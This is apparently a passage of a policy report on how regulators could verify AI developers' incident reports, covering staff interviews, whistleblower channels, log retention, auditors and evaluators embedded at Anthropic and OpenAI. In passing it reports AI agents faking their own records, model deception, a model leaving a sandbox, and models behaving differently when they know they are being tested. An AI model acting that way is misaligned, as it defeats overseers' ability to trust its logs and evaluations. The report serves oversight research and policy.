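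This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law, and why OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. They also have more self-interested reasons. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, and a company that helps write the definition of a reportable incident can make sure it suits its own incidents. OpenAI's proposal to California would have covered break-ins but probably not false statements to the police.

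A common rule would also have to apply to newcomers. In New York, new garages responded most strongly to competition, probably because they had few regular customers and most closed within two years. Similarly, a small AI developer that is running out of money has little reputation to protect and may expect to close before a regulator finishes an investigation. SB 53's fines would not apply to it, because they cover only large developers.

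## Proposals for checking developers' answers

Fines work poorly when incidents are hard to discover, so most proposals for improving self-reports try to make discovery more likely. They would let someone other than the company's managers read the logs, question the staff or test the model. Some of these checks were in use by late November 2026, but those that gave outsiders the most access were voluntary.

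| Check | Who does the checking | What it could improve most | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government interviews with staff | Officials | Noticing events, and truthfulness | Proposed |
| Protected channels for employees | Employees who come forward | Truthfulness | In operation in California and the EU |
| Duty to preserve logs | Any later investigator | Completeness | 15 states have demanded it of OpenAI |
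| Shared reporting scheme | Officials, rival developers and independent experts | Judging what to report | Proposed |
| California's auditor laws | Private auditors | Truthfulness about compliance | Signed, but the register is not open |
| Illinois's annual audits | Auditors | Truthfulness about compliance | Due from 2028 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | METR | Potentially all four steps | In operation since October |
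| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Noticing events | Agreements announced on 16 November |
| The EU's own test facilities | The AI Office | Truthfulness about current models | Under construction in September |

### What staff can tell an investigator

In 2024 Wasil and others proposed that governments hold structured interviews with staff at AI laboratories, in which officials ask each person prepared questions. An engineer may have seen strange behaviour that nobody has written up, or may think an incident more serious than the company's report suggests. Officials can also compare answers. If three engineers remember an alert that the company's written reply leaves out, officials can ask for more information about it.

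What officials learn from interviews depends on whom they interview. At Cruise, which had almost 4,000 employees, a director described the car's second movement in a channel with 77 members. An official who interviewed 20 employees at random the next day would have had about a 32% chance of reaching at least one member of that channel.

1 − (1 − 77/4,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.32

Officials would do better to choose interviewees by job, starting with those who respond to security alerts. If the company chooses them, it can leave out everyone who knows about the problem. Staff may also say less with a company lawyer in the room.

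Protected channels let people with relevant information come forward themselves. California's SB 53 requires developers to set up an internal channel for safety concerns and tell employees about their rights. Employees can also sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European AI Office has an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use it, but EU law would do little to protect her job.

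Channels like these matter most for incidents that leave no trace outside the company. In the earlier example, a developer expected a 2% chance that anyone would discover its model's deception, so the expected fine was $24 million. Suppose ten employees know about the deception and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%, which raises the expected fine to about $480 million.

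1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The calculation only works if those ten employees have protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for it. A court might decide, for example, that the people who looked into OpenAI's alert on 27 June were not working on critical safety incidents, because they were handling what seemed to be a security problem. An employee who reports something like the visa applications could also find that it broke none of the rules the channel covers.

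### Keeping the logs

An investigator can confirm an employee's account much more easily if the logs still exist. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it to keep its records of the Hugging Face attack, but by then the company knew it was under suspicion. A general record-keeping duty would require every developer to keep the logs of its training runs, tests and internal use for a fixed period, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

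A six-month retention period would probably be too short. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 breach in August, so under a six-month rule it could have deleted the evidence before then. A one-year rule would have covered that case.

The cost of storing records seems manageable. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1 million a month, which is what OpenAI was spending on two days of searching them.

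50,000 × $20 = $1,000,000

Stored logs can still be inaccurate, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records. A developer could reduce this risk by sending the logs straight to a system its agents can't reach. It could also give the regulator a daily "fingerprint" of the logs, a short code that no longer matches them if somebody changes even one character. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents from the code, but could use it years later to check whether the logs it received were the originals. If an agent had faked a record before the developer calculated the code, the regulator could not detect the fake this way.

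### A reporting scheme with a deposit

Interviews and logs are most useful to an investigator who already has a question. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers would routinely share safety information. Governments, rival developers and independent experts would all receive test results, safety measures, and reports of incidents and near-misses, but only governments would receive details of training runs and planned uses. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. Reports to rivals could omit the developer's name, but governments would know it.

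The scheme could help companies judge what to report, because each would see what the others considered worth reporting. It might also prompt them to search their own logs for faults that others report, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's admission in July. But a developer could contribute a few trivial incidents and receive everyone else's serious ones. Rivals could also often guess the source of an anonymous report, because there are so few leading developers.

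Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. This might work even on a company that expects to close before a regulator can fine it, because the company would already have paid. However, such a company may be the least able to afford a deposit, and it could decline to join a voluntary scheme.

The paper proposes that a compulsory scheme include a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability arising from its participation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a developer would want one. The protection would need limits, because if it covered the incident as well as the report, a company might avoid compensating its victims by reporting first. The paper also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that auditors approved by the regulator could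 help detect such misreporting.

Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which employed two of his co-authors. That may partly explain the paper's attention to developers' worries, but the worries are real. Kolt and his co-authors share Shavell's concern that compulsory disclosure could discourage testing.

### Auditors in California and Illinois

Audits are meant to check whether a company did what it promised. SB 53 doesn't require audits, and ARI warns that the state may therefore be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

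In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-tier system. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limits and whether the client followed its own safety standards.

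SB 813 adds a voluntary higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in AI risk. The state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. It should open the register that year, but Mondaq gives two different deadlines for this, 1 May and 1 December.

A developer gains little from an audit under these laws. If somebody sues it over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audits also cover only compliance with state law. California's emergency agency decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, so an auditor could conclude that the company had met its reporting duties and not mention the missed warnings. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but these can come many months after an incident.

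In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on whether to place verifiers inside AI companies and whether to count events like the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

Four experts advised on the answer, including Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors. Their recommendations of 18 November, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) sets out, would have California:

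- license auditors, and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise
- consider assigning auditors to companies itself
- protect contractors and former employees who report problems
- require reports of more kinds of incident, and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours
- order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

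The shutdown power would give the state a threat more like the one the DMV held over Cruise. However, it is aimed at dangerous systems, so it would do little to deter a company from giving a misleading answer about a system it had already contained. The whole package still needs legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

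*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, is more cautious than the recommendations, which came out eight days later. It argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks. It therefore treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. It recommends better evaluation and incident reporting, and says California should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

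The Carnegie report also discusses how officials should sort incident reports by importance. Sorting would become urgent if California adopted the wider reporting duty, because officials could miss a serious report among many minor ones. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the state's emergency agency, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Evidently, few people understand these systems well enough to check them.

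### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also learn little from these tests about whether the company's monitors cover all its internal use, or how staff respond to an alert.

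Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Six people now have company hardware and office space. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

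This arrangement could improve every step from noticing an incident to reporting it truthfully. METR could spot an incident in a log, ask why the company did not count it as reportable, and compare the published account with the evidence. But because the arrangement excludes privileged material, METR might be unable to read the most useful analysis of a future breach if Anthropic's lawyers led the investigation.

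OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower assignments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
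- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as a six-week pilot.

As described, none of these assignments involves checking what OpenAI has told a regulator. METR's work on monitoring may be the most relevant, since OpenAI missed several warnings in the summer. If METR finds that a monitor does not cover part of the training run, OpenAI can no longer honestly claim that it would have noticed any incident there.

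The terms at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, though OpenAI can restrict how much supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

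Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably put off an engineer with a serious concern. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal chat. In the Cruise case, similar internal messages showed what staff knew and when.

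OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and accepts that it plausibly meets the looser White House accord. But he thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

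Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes a method that would suit regulators, in which evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. A claim such as "our monitor reads every internal run" is easy to test against the logs. The weakness is that the developer makes the claims and may make only vague ones. A regulator could avoid this by writing the claims itself, using the developer's answers to earlier information requests.

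### Secrecy, security and six pairs of eyes

Developers have good reasons to limit outside access. Details of how they train a model are valuable to rivals, and some safety findings would help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators can resolve part of this conflict between confidentiality and outside checking by reading confidential material and publishing only their evidence and conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so it helps if they can say where the company has removed something.

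Negotiations over this have been difficult. Before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA. METR then proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Each person with access to a model's weights is one more person a thief could trick or bribe. Having evaluators work on company hardware in a secure room on the company's premises reduces that risk. Evaluators don't need the weights to find out whether staff ignored an alert, so a regulator could ask for wide access to records and much narrower access to the model.

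Time may be the hardest practical limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

A sampling calculation supports him. If the six evaluators at Anthropic each read 500 random transcripts from the 9.2 million that the company's scan flagged last summer, and found no breach, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts contains a breach.

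(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But one in 1,000 of 9.2 million is 9,200, so there could still be thousands of breaches.

Six evaluators can learn more by testing the company's search than by repeating it. For example, they could hide 50 realistic fake incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. The company's staff must not know which records are fake. If the search finds 40, it probably catches about 80% of similar incidents, although real ones may be harder to recognise than the fakes.

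### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same worry from evaluators and asks what they leave unsaid because of it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

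In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, but it is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing a partner.

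Having the state assign auditors would stop companies from choosing their own. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, which also used a central fund and back-checks. Under the California experts' proposal, companies would still pay fees to auditors, with a surcharge to fund public computing. That may be acceptable if the state sets the fee and decides who gets the next job, because the company then couldn't reward a lenient auditor. The reported recommendations don't mention back-checks, though the ten-year rule on keeping documents would make them possible.

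Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan worries about companies that volunteer for tests just to reassure the public. A regulator can raise a weak legal minimum, but it can do little about a voluntary test that a company designed so that it would pass.

Governments can avoid relying on private evaluators by testing models themselves. In September 2026 the European Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to the German trade news site etailment. The Commission did not say which models it would test.

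With its own facilities, the AI Office could run a model under the conditions a developer had described and compare the results. If the developer said that its model left a sandbox in one run out of 10,000 and the AI Office found one in 50, the office would have a strong reason to demand the original logs. A low rate in the office's own tests would be less conclusive, because Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.
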